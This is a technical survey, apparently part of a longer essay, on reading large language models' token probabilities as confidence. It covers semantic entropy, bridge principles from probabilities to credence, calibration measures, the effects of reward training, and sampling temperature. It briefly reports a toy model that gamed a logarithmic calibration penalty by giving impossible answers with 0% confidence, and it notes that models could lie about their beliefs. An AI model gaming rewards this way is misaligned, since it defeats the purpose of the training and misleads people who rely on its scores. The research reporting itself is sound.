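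The geometric mean remains popular because the product heavily penalizes long replies. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, use it as a baseline for their own method of getting models to admit ignorance, though they could compute it for only one of their three models because the other two did not supply token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues also average logprobs, and concede that the practice has had some empirical success but has "little theoretical justification". Holtzman and colleagues suggest a possible reason for its success. Vocabularies tend to consist of tokens that are about equally common, so a string's length is a rough guide to how improbable it is in general. Adjusting for length would then have part of the same effect as their correction. That would be a reason to use the geometric mean to rank replies, but not to interpret a value of 0.67 as a 67% probability.

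Padding with near-certain words doesn't affect the minimum, but the minimum may fall on a token that has nothing to do with the answer. In "The capital is Paris", it falls on "The", where the model was choosing between ways to begin. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses a similar score, the highest token entropy in a stretch of text, as one of the baselines for a different detector. Restricting the stretch to a name or a date would leave out the opening words.

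The first answer token ignores how likely the opening words were, but its probability still depends on them. "Paris" has a probability of 1.00 after "It's" and 0.80 after "The capital is". Weighting each by the probability of its opening, and adding the reply that starts with "Paris" directly, gives back the probability of the answer:

$$0.45 + 0.25 \times 1.00 + 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.90$$

A single reply shows only one of these three terms. The first answer token also may not determine the answer, since "New" could begin New York or New Delhi. These problems mostly disappear when the model replies with a single letter from A to D, which is one reason many of the calibration measurements in the next section use that format.

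### Semantic entropy

Nobody can list every string that a model might write, so in practice one estimates the probability of an answer from samples. Farquhar and colleagues ask a model the same question ten times and group the replies by meaning. Two replies go into the same group if each entails the other, given the question. They use another language model, GPT-3.5, to check this. Replies with similar spelling can belong in different groups. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

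Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over these groups:

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

For the replies about France it is

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

The entropy over the five separate strings is 1.33. The difference of 1.00 comes entirely from the choice of wording within each group. If the model always answered Paris, in whatever words, the semantic entropy would be 0.

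In the main version of the method, Farquhar and colleagues average the logprobs of each reply, as in the geometric mean, instead of using plain sequence probabilities. They then rescale the group totals so that they add up to 1. For the five replies, counting each once, this gives Paris 0.76 and an entropy of 0.56. A simpler version only counts how many samples fall into each group. It performed about as well and also works with models that don't return logprobs.

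Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the entropy. A model that answers Paris 90% of the time will answer Paris all ten times in about 35% of such trials, making the estimated entropy 0. More samples would help, but each one costs money and requires more comparisons of meaning. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

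Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, semantic entropy ranked the right one as more certain about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over strings with the same averaging of logprobs. The ten-point difference suggests that much of the variation in the strings came from wording.

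The grouping can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method treated these as different answers and flagged the reply as unreliable, although all three were right. A date and a year do differ in meaning, and whether the difference matters depends on the purpose of the question. Long texts need more preparation, because one sample of a biography might begin with the person's family and another with their profession, even if the model is sure of both. For these texts, the researchers split the text into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions.

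Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes consistently, as Farquhar said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024). The model that wrote "14 March 1872" with a probability of 0.90 would have low semantic entropy even though the year is wrong. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adds that sequence probabilities can be highly sensitive to small changes in the model, so the entropy computed from them needs a margin of error too.

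### Three attempts to get from tokens to belief

Grouping turns the probability of a string into the probability that the model gives a certain answer. This probability may not be the model's credence, or degree of belief, in that answer. Keeling and Street take credences to be mental states that, together with an agent's desires, explain what the agent does. They consider it plausible but unproven that language models have such states. Even if models do, we still need a rule for deriving credences from token probabilities, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. They examine three such principles, using yes-or-no questions so that a single token can be a full answer.

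Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model gives the next token these probabilities:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 |
| Absolutely | 0.10 |
| No | 0.08 |
| Probably | 0.12 |
| All others | 0.10 |

The Simple Bridge Principle takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence. If $X$ is the proposition that Fincher directed the film and $s_X$ is the question, then

$$cr(X) = P(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

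which is 0.60 here. But "Absolutely" affirms the same proposition, as do "yes" with a small letter and "sure". Counting only one of them is arbitrary. This is the Paris problem again.

The Additive Bridge Principle adds up the whole class of affirmative tokens, $C_{\text{Yes}}$:

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} P(t \mid s_X)$$

This gives 0.70. But the model also gives some probability to tokens that neither affirm nor deny anything, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke", so the credences in $X$ and its opposite, here 0.70 and 0.08, don't add up to 1. Some of the missing 0.22 is on these stray tokens and doesn't reflect doubt about Fincher.

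The Normalised Bridge Principle leaves such tokens out and divides by what remains:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} P(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} P(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} P(t \mid s_X)}$$

This gives 0.70/0.78, or about 0.90. But it discards "Probably" along with "triangle", even though "Probably" expresses an attitude to the proposition. This makes little difference in the table, but it matters a lot if a model gives "Unlikely" a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.05 and "No" 0.01. The principle then assigns the proposition a credence of 0.05/0.06, or 83%, even though the model would answer "Unlikely" 90% of the time.

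One could try to count "Probably" as a partial yes. If it stands for 75%, the first distribution gives

$$\frac{0.70 + 0.75 \times 0.12}{0.90} \approx 0.88$$

Keeling and Street object that this mixes two scales with no obvious way to convert between them. The 0.12 is how likely the model is to use the word, and the 75% is the degree of belief that the word expresses. A model with a 75% degree of belief might well output "Probably" every time, just as a model with a 60% degree of belief about the coin can output "60%" with a token probability of 0.99.

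Even a rule that solved this would face another objection. A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the two questions ask the same thing. If one yields 0.90 and the other 0.80, nothing in the bridge principles indicates which is the credence. One could average over many phrasings, but Keeling and Street think that this would need its own argument for why the average should track what the model believes. (They also argue from the temperature setting, which belongs with the discussion of sampling.)

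### Belief as assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend almost the same ratio that Keeling and Street reject. They always ask "Is it the case that p?" and define the model's credence in $p$ as

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of all the ways to assent, including longer ones like "I couldn't agree more", and $ds(p)$ is the same for dissent. They call this the Minimal Assent Connection. They suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough in practice.

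Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that p" or "It seems to me to be unlikely". A rational speaker's expressions of confidence should match the speaker's credence, and testing whether a model's expressions do so requires a measure of credence that doesn't already include them. This reasonably answers the complaint that the exclusion is arbitrary, but it still leaves the model in the example above with a credence of 83% in something it calls unlikely, calculated from 6% of its probability. Hofweber and colleagues could say that this model describes its own beliefs badly, but it seems at least as natural to say that the formula fails to measure what the model believes.

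Nothing in the definition guarantees that the credences in $p$ and in not-$p$ add up to 1, because the model answers a separate question about each. Suppose they come out as 0.9 and 0.6. Hofweber and colleagues treat this as a failure of rationality in the model and not as a flaw in the definition. They rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce, which measures inaccuracy by the squared distance between each credence and the truth, counted as 1 or 0:

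| Credences in p and not-p | Inaccuracy if p is true | Inaccuracy if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The second pair is more accurate whether or not $p$ is true, so an agent that aims at the truth has a reason not to hold the first. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that are more accurate in every case.

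The argument only applies to something that aims at the truth, and Hofweber and colleagues don't think base models do. A base model's internal states serve their function if they help predict text, even false text, so they aren't beliefs. Training that rewards truthful answers can change this, so post-trained models may have beliefs.

This is a problem for the formula because training on rewards also pushes a model towards its best guess, as with the coin. If a model's information makes a claim 60% likely, the model may learn to say "yes" every time, and the formula would then assign a credence of 1 to a claim the model has only weak reason to accept. So on this account, the models most likely to have beliefs are also the ones whose answers are most likely to overstate their confidence.

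Fixing the question as "Is it the case that p?" doesn't answer the objection about wording either. It gives a well-defined number, but another phrasing would give a different number that is just as well defined. The proposal also covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. If a model could lie, its probability of saying "yes" would show what it was likely to say rather than what it believed.

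### Calibrating the grouped probabilities

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) sets aside the question of belief and examines only whether grouped probabilities help to predict what is true. In its running example, a model reads a patient's record and recommends what to do. It gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. When the same information is reworded, the probabilities change to 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase is now different, but the two phrases mean the same thing, and their combined probability is still 0.60.

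Before seeing any test results, the researcher decides which phrases express which state. Suppose the urgent phrases have a total probability of 0.60, "routine follow-up" has 0.25, "insufficient information" has 0.10 and everything else has 0.05. The researcher divides the first three by their total of 0.95, which gives about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, and records the unmatched 0.05 as a warning sign. Finally, a formula fitted to earlier cases with known probabilities converts these numbers into an estimate for each state. In Dixon's illustration, the estimates are 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01, which puts "urgent" and "routine follow-up" nearly level.

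Keeping track of the unmatched part matters because dividing by a small total magnifies errors. Dixon proves that if the errors in the grouped probabilities add up to $e$, and the matched phrases have a total probability of at least $m$ (with $m$ larger than $e$), then the errors after the division add up to at most $2e/m$. With $e$ = 0.03, this bound is 0.075 if the matched phrases have 80% of the probability, but 0.30 if they have 20%. The model that nearly always said "Unlikely" left only 6% for "Yes" and "No", so the 83% is not very trustworthy.

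Dixon tested the calibration on two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, using 520 made-up scenarios with exactly known probabilities. He fitted the formula on 240 of them and kept 100 for the final test. The average error on those 100, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (which is 0 when two distributions are identical), was about 0.04 for both models. The correlation between the entropy of a model's word probabilities and the entropy of the correct distribution was about −0.001 before calibration and 0.74 afterwards. In this experiment, the entropy of the raw word probabilities therefore didn't show how uncertain a situation was, but the probabilities still contained information about that uncertainty.

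In a separate test on 200 short market commentaries, grouped phrase probabilities identified the correct one of four states 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the percentages the same model stated when asked. The token probabilities were the better source here, although Wagner and Abend prefer stated ones in principle.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a narrow setting. In the scenarios with known probabilities, the models had to reply with one of three permitted codes, which took nearly all the probability, so that part of the study did not test how well one can group free-form wordings. When the prompt was paraphrased, the result stayed within a preset margin in 94% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Just putting the evidence before the definitions of the states reduced these figures to 71% and 81%. Dixon makes no claim about what the models believe.

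His method shows which of Keeling and Street's objections matter for which purpose. Synonyms and stray tokens are a problem for everyone, but grouping synonyms and recording the unmatched probability mostly deals with them. The objections about "probably" and wording are much more serious if the probabilities are meant as literal credences. A degree of belief in a proposition shouldn't change when the question is reworded, and no formula so far gives a number that stays the same. I think these two objections are decisive against reading any of the three bridge principles literally, but they don't rule out that models have credences some other method could find.

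Neither objection rules out a statistical signal. Someone who wants to know how often a model's answers are right can keep the wording of the question the same and check the results. They can also treat "Probably" as a separate category. If "Probably" is the most likely reply for 500 claims and 350 of them are true, then in that setting the reply corresponds to a 70% chance that a claim is true, whatever the word means elsewhere. A new prompt or model needs a new check, as the effect of moving the evidence shows.

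Calibration works only if the probabilities differ between strong and weak answers. If training has pushed the probability of the first guess to 0.9999 on every question about minor composers, no formula later fitted to those probabilities can separate the good guesses from the bad ones.

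## How well token probabilities track correctness

Researchers measure whether token probabilities match how often answers are right. They separately measure whether right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones.

The usual measure of the match is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by probability, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

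$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Suppose again that a model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 with 90% confidence and gets 72 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 0.18, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.09.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, counting ties as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model above gets 0.51 because its answers scored at 90% are hardly more likely to be right than those scored at 70%.

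A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Here are two ways to score 100 answers, of which 60 are right:

| Method | Score of right answers | Score of wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| High scores | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 1 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. The high scores are badly overconfident, but rejecting every answer that scores below 0.98 would catch all 40 errors. Rescaling could also bring the expected calibration error (ECE) of the high scores down to 0, but it can't separate answers that all have the same score.

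The ECE also depends on how often the model is right. If every answer has a probability close to 1, the ECE is roughly the share of wrong answers, so it falls as the model becomes more accurate, even if the probabilities still don't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Early results on multiple-choice questions

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four base models from Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt labelled the answer options (A), (B) and so on, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters. The largest models were well calibrated on several question sets, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

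Calibration also depended on the question format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" extends the method to answers in a model's own words by showing the model one of its answers and asking whether it is (A) true or (B) false. Without worked examples, the probability the model gave to "true", called P(True), was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than answers in general.

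In a quick test by Kadavath and colleagues, a post-trained model looked very miscalibrated. Dividing all its logits by 2.5 before computing the probabilities largely fixed this on three sets of questions. When there are two options, this division lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86. They warned that more intensive reward training might distort the probabilities in ways that no such adjustment could fix.

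OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was weaker after reinforcement learning. Both versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so a loss of knowledge doesn't explain the change.

### Calibration of answers in free text

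The answers in these tests were single tokens, the letters A to D, so the results don't show whether calibration extends to longer answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this on open-weight models from Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA).

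For each question, the model was given five worked examples, and 50 replies were sampled and grouped by answer. The most common answer counted as the model's answer, and its share of the replies as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies give Paris as the answer, the confidence is 70%.

The worked examples also set whether the model replied with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Counting the base and post-trained versions of each model, there were more than 650 tests.

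| Version | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Reliably calibrated | Reliably calibrated | Underconfident on maths |
| Post-trained | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Only the base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of the letters that label answer options. Small models may be worse at matching letters to options than at answering in their own words.

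### How pretraining can calibrate whole answers

How often these base models give an answer matches that answer's chance of being right, though nobody trained them for this. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the match as a side effect of the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose a base model is miscalibrated: on questions where it puts 70% of its probability on one answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The network could reduce its loss by multiplying the probability of every string that gives this answer by 6/7, and the probability of every other string by 4/3. The answer would then have a probability of 60%, and the average loss on correct answers would change by

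$$0.6 \ln\frac{7}{6} + 0.4 \ln\frac{3}{4} \approx -0.023$$

So a simple adjustment would lower the loss of a miscalibrated model. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the converse also holds, which means that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss.

They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. This seems plausible, since developers watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training past that point because they care more about accuracy, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

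The remaining question is when the adjustment is easy to learn. It applies to whole answers, but the network can only change the probability of the next token. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the model answered Paris with a probability of 0.90. Suppose that on questions like this one, its main answer is right only 80% of the time. Correcting the total to 0.80 changes the probabilities of the first token as follows:

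| First token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| It's | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| The | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Lyon | 0.05 | 0.10 |

"It's" becomes less likely because it always led to Paris, and "The" becomes more likely because a fifth of the replies that began with it gave Lyon as the answer. The probability of "Paris" after "The capital is" also has to fall from 0.80 to 0.64. The network can make these changes only if it can predict, before the first token, how often each opening will lead to each answer, but it doesn't need any information about which answer is right.

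Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a network has such predictions at every step, a small addition to it can make the correction. They have no full proof that training will find the correction, so they also tested the idea by training a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on learned to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers to GSM8K questions. The models whose add-ons predicted best also tended to be the best calibrated. This supports the explanation, but the test covered only one family of models and one set of questions.

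### Why reward training and reasoning break it

The argument depends on the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a model for giving 70% to an answer that is right 60% of the time. Training on rewards has no such penalty and can push the probability of the model's best guess towards 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral-7B and a version trained with cross-entropy on example replies were better calibrated than a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

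The argument also fails when the model has to reason before answering. On a hard maths problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem, so it can't make the correction at the first token.

The underconfidence of base models that reason first depends partly on how accuracy is defined. Suppose 30 of 50 replies reach the right answer and the other 20 make different mistakes. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. If this happens on every question, the most common answer is right 100% of the time, so the model looks underconfident by 40 points. But a single sampled reply is right only 60% of the time, which matches the model's confidence.

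Developers now commonly train reasoning models with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition maths. Its accuracy improved, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence also increased, from 0.312 to 0.362 on a version of the ECE that counts only overconfident bins. The paper defines confidence as the product of the token probabilities, but the reported figures are probably adjusted for length, because a 500-token solution would need an average token probability of about 99.97% to reach a product of 0.88.

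*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that reward training can also make a model worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which is harder to repair than overconfidence. The paper's remedy, tested on two small Qwen maths models, prevented this decline and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary reward training.

Adding calibration to the reward can reduce accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues point out that a model's more confident replies are usually right more often, so training that lowers its confidence moves probability towards replies that are more often wrong. They avoid this by having the model state its confidence after its answer and rewarding the solution tokens and the confidence tokens separately. Across five sets of maths problems, this reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reward training.

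The choice of penalty also affects accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards right answers and subtracts a penalty for the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome. Suppose a model has a one-in-three chance of guessing right and states that confidence. With a squared penalty, its expected reward is 1/3 − 2/9, or about 0.11. With a logarithmic penalty, it is about −0.30, so the model does better by giving an answer that cannot be right with 0% confidence, which earns 0. In a toy task, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give such answers, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0%. With the squared penalty, the ECE was 0.02 and the accuracy 34.4%.

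*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) measures confidence with two vocabulary tokens reserved for that purpose. It trains their relative probability to match the chance that the answer is right. On maths and code, this gave better accuracy and calibration than the other methods it tested.

Reasoning can also make the confidence a model states in words better calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason first, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. This is compatible with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured how often repeated replies agree. A model states its confidence after reasoning, when signs of trouble such as backtracking are already in its input. But more reasoning doesn't always help. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025)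 found that calibration improved as long as the extra reasoning made answers more accurate. On SimpleQA, where accuracy levelled off, more reasoning made calibration worse.

### Which tokens to read

When a model reasons before answering, the probabilities of its final answer tokens are a poor measure of its doubt. If its working ends with the error "17 × 3 = 41", it will almost certainly answer 41. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, using five open-weight models with three to eight billion parameters and three sets of maths word problems. (The ICML 2026 conference lists what appears to be a version of the study as *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*.) They compared the average probability of the answer tokens with the average over the whole response, including the reasoning. They also tested P(True) and dropout, a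 method that switches off random parts of the network several times and measures how much the answer's probabilities change.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, whole response | ECE, P(True) | ECE, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
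| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

For Qwen3-8B, the ECE of the answer tokens equaled the share of wrong answers, as one would expect if nearly every answer had a probability close to 1. The average over the whole response did better. The average token probability tended to rise during responses that ended in a right answer and fall during those that ended in a wrong one. The difference at any single token was small, but these differences added up over the response.

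The whole-response score may have done well on GSM8K partly by luck. If Llama was overconfident throughout GSMHard, its average confidence there was 0.350 + 0.457, or about 0.81. That is close to its accuracy on GSM8K, so a score that barely changes with difficulty could look well calibrated on the easier problems. Dropout did much better on GSMHard, but it requires choosing how much of the network to switch off for each model and set of questions, and each answer needs about five extra passes.

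Fitting a correction to answers known to be right or wrong lowered the ECE of Llama's answer tokens on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064, and as few as 50 examples often helped substantially. But replacing every probability with the model's overall accuracy would also bring the ECE close to 0, so a low ECE doesn't show that the corrected probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Corrections also transferred unreliably. One fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same dataset by 0.458.

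With short factual answers and no reasoning, a single token can be enough. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, took the 100 most likely candidates for the first token that carries the answer, computed their entropy $H$, and defined

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

One study tested three models of seven to eight billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. A score based on the first token's probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among sampled answers and 0.700 for the models' stated confidence. The first-token score beat agreement among samples by a statistically significant margin in only three of six comparisons, but it requires one reply instead of eleven. Combining the two raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, so they seem to detect mostly the same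 uncertainty.

The score is useful for ranking, but it isn't a probability of being right. If the model splits its probability evenly between two first tokens, the score is still 0.85. Gabriel and Wang also note that the score can't be expected to catch falsehoods that the model considers highly probable, such as the wrong date for the composer's death.

### Token probabilities compared with stated confidence

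On medical exam questions, token probabilities were clearly better than stated confidence at picking out wrong answers. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence and from 0.67 to 0.83 for token probabilities. The models typically stated a confidence between 90 and 100 out of 100, which leaves little room to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities also did better in further tests in Chinese and French, but none of the models was perfectly calibrated and most tended to be overconfident.

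Whether token probability is better calibrated than stated confidence can depend on how hard the questions are. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, five small models answered only 16 to 29% of the ten-option questions in MMLU-Pro correctly. Stated confidence was much worse calibrated than token probability for all five. For Llama-3.2-3B, the ECE was 0.625 for stated confidence and 0.085 for token probability. On four easier sets of questions, neither measure was consistently better. The models seem to have stated high confidence whatever the difficulty, which produces less calibration error when most answers are right.

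Results differ for translation, because a sentence usually has several good translations that split the probability. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, asked two models to translate from English into five languages and compared their confidence in each token with errors that human annotators had marked. Neither token probabilities nor stated confidence found errors well, and they performed about equally. The two measures had little or no correlation. In calibration charts for Llama 3 70B, both measures underestimated how often tokens were right, the opposite of the usual result on exam questions.

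Even on the same questions, studies can reach opposite conclusions because they read the token probability in different places. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had five models answer questions from four datasets and state a confidence in each answer. They then kept the answers and stated confidences fixed and measured the token probability of each answer in different contexts. In one, the answer followed just the question. In another, it followed the full prompt that had produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The averages over all 20 combinations of model and dataset were:

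| Confidence measure | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after just the question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than the token probability read after just the question, but worse than the token probability read after the original prompt. The two token probabilities had nearly identical ECEs, although the first averaged 0.149 and was usually too low, while the second averaged 0.732 and was always too high. On each measure, switching between the two token probabilities clearly changed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations.

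Most of the difference came from the instruction. A model that sees only a question may be about to write a full sentence, so it gives a short answer a low probability even if it would have given the same answer in different words. This is a good reason to read the probability in the prompt that produced the answer, but other technical choices can also affect comparisons. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found that the choice of how to normalize the probabilities of the answer letters changed the ECE by an average of 0.149.

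Studies also differ in what they measure. The earlier study by Tian and colleagues that favored stated probabilities measured calibration, while the clearest results here for token probabilities are about ranking. Both findings can be true of the same model, because post-training can make token probabilities overconfident while the order they give the answers stays fairly informative. On the whole, these studies favor token probabilities for deciding which short answers to check, but they mostly tested small or old models.

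### Why a calibrated model can still state falsehoods

Better calibration wouldn't by itself stop a model from making things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has no information about a person's birthday and assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a date sampled from them will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

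In a test described in "Why Language Models Hallucinate", DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Sampling several replies reveals this kind of error, unlike the composer's wrong date, because the answers disagree.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a minimum rate of such errors for facts that follow no pattern, and Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that can say "I don't know". The minimum depends on the singleton rate $s$, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer only once. This rate indicates how many other questions never appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. With at least $W$ possible wrong answers to each question and $N$ training examples, the error rate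 is very likely to be at least

$$s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

For birthdays, $W$ is 364. If 20% of a billion training examples are singletons, the minimum is about 19% minus $\delta$.

The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the training text each give to the strings that the model rates as likely. Kalai and colleagues liken a model with a small $\delta$ to a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches the share of rainy days. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small because, if it were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues make much the same argument.

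The result concerns calibration to the training text, so it doesn't mean that every model must make things up. A model that answers only what it knows and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it no longer reproduces how often people answer such questions in text. Post-training could move a model towards this behavior. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then scores better on average than "I don't know".

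They propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A guess that is right 60% of the time would score −3 on average, so the model would do better to say that it doesn't know.

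## What the sampling step adds

If two people repeatedly ask the same model the same question, one can get "1872" in 55% of replies and the other in all of them, only because their samplers have different settings.

### Temperature

The best-known setting is the temperature, $T$. The program divides every logit by it before applying the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, so the likeliest token gains probability. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and spreads the probability out. Here is the toy vocabulary with logits 4, 2 and 1 again, with its tokens now named A, B and C:

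| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 0.91 |

The order of the tokens stays the same at every temperature.

The program draws a token using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose numbers look random but repeat exactly if it starts from the same number, called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the draw as a lookup. The program lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, generates a number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. At a temperature of 1, A covers the stretch up to 0.844 and B the stretch from there to 0.958, so a draw of 0.9 gives B. At a temperature of 0.5, A covers the stretch up to 0.980, so the same draw gives A.

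Users can't always choose the temperature. AWS's *Request and Response* gives a range of 0 to 1 for Anthropic's Claude models, with 1 as the default. But according to OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, setting the temperature or either of the two cut-offs described next has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

### Greedy choice, top-k and top-p

The formula doesn't work at a temperature of 0 because it would divide by zero. Programs that accept this setting usually take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In the toy case, greedy decoding always picks A.

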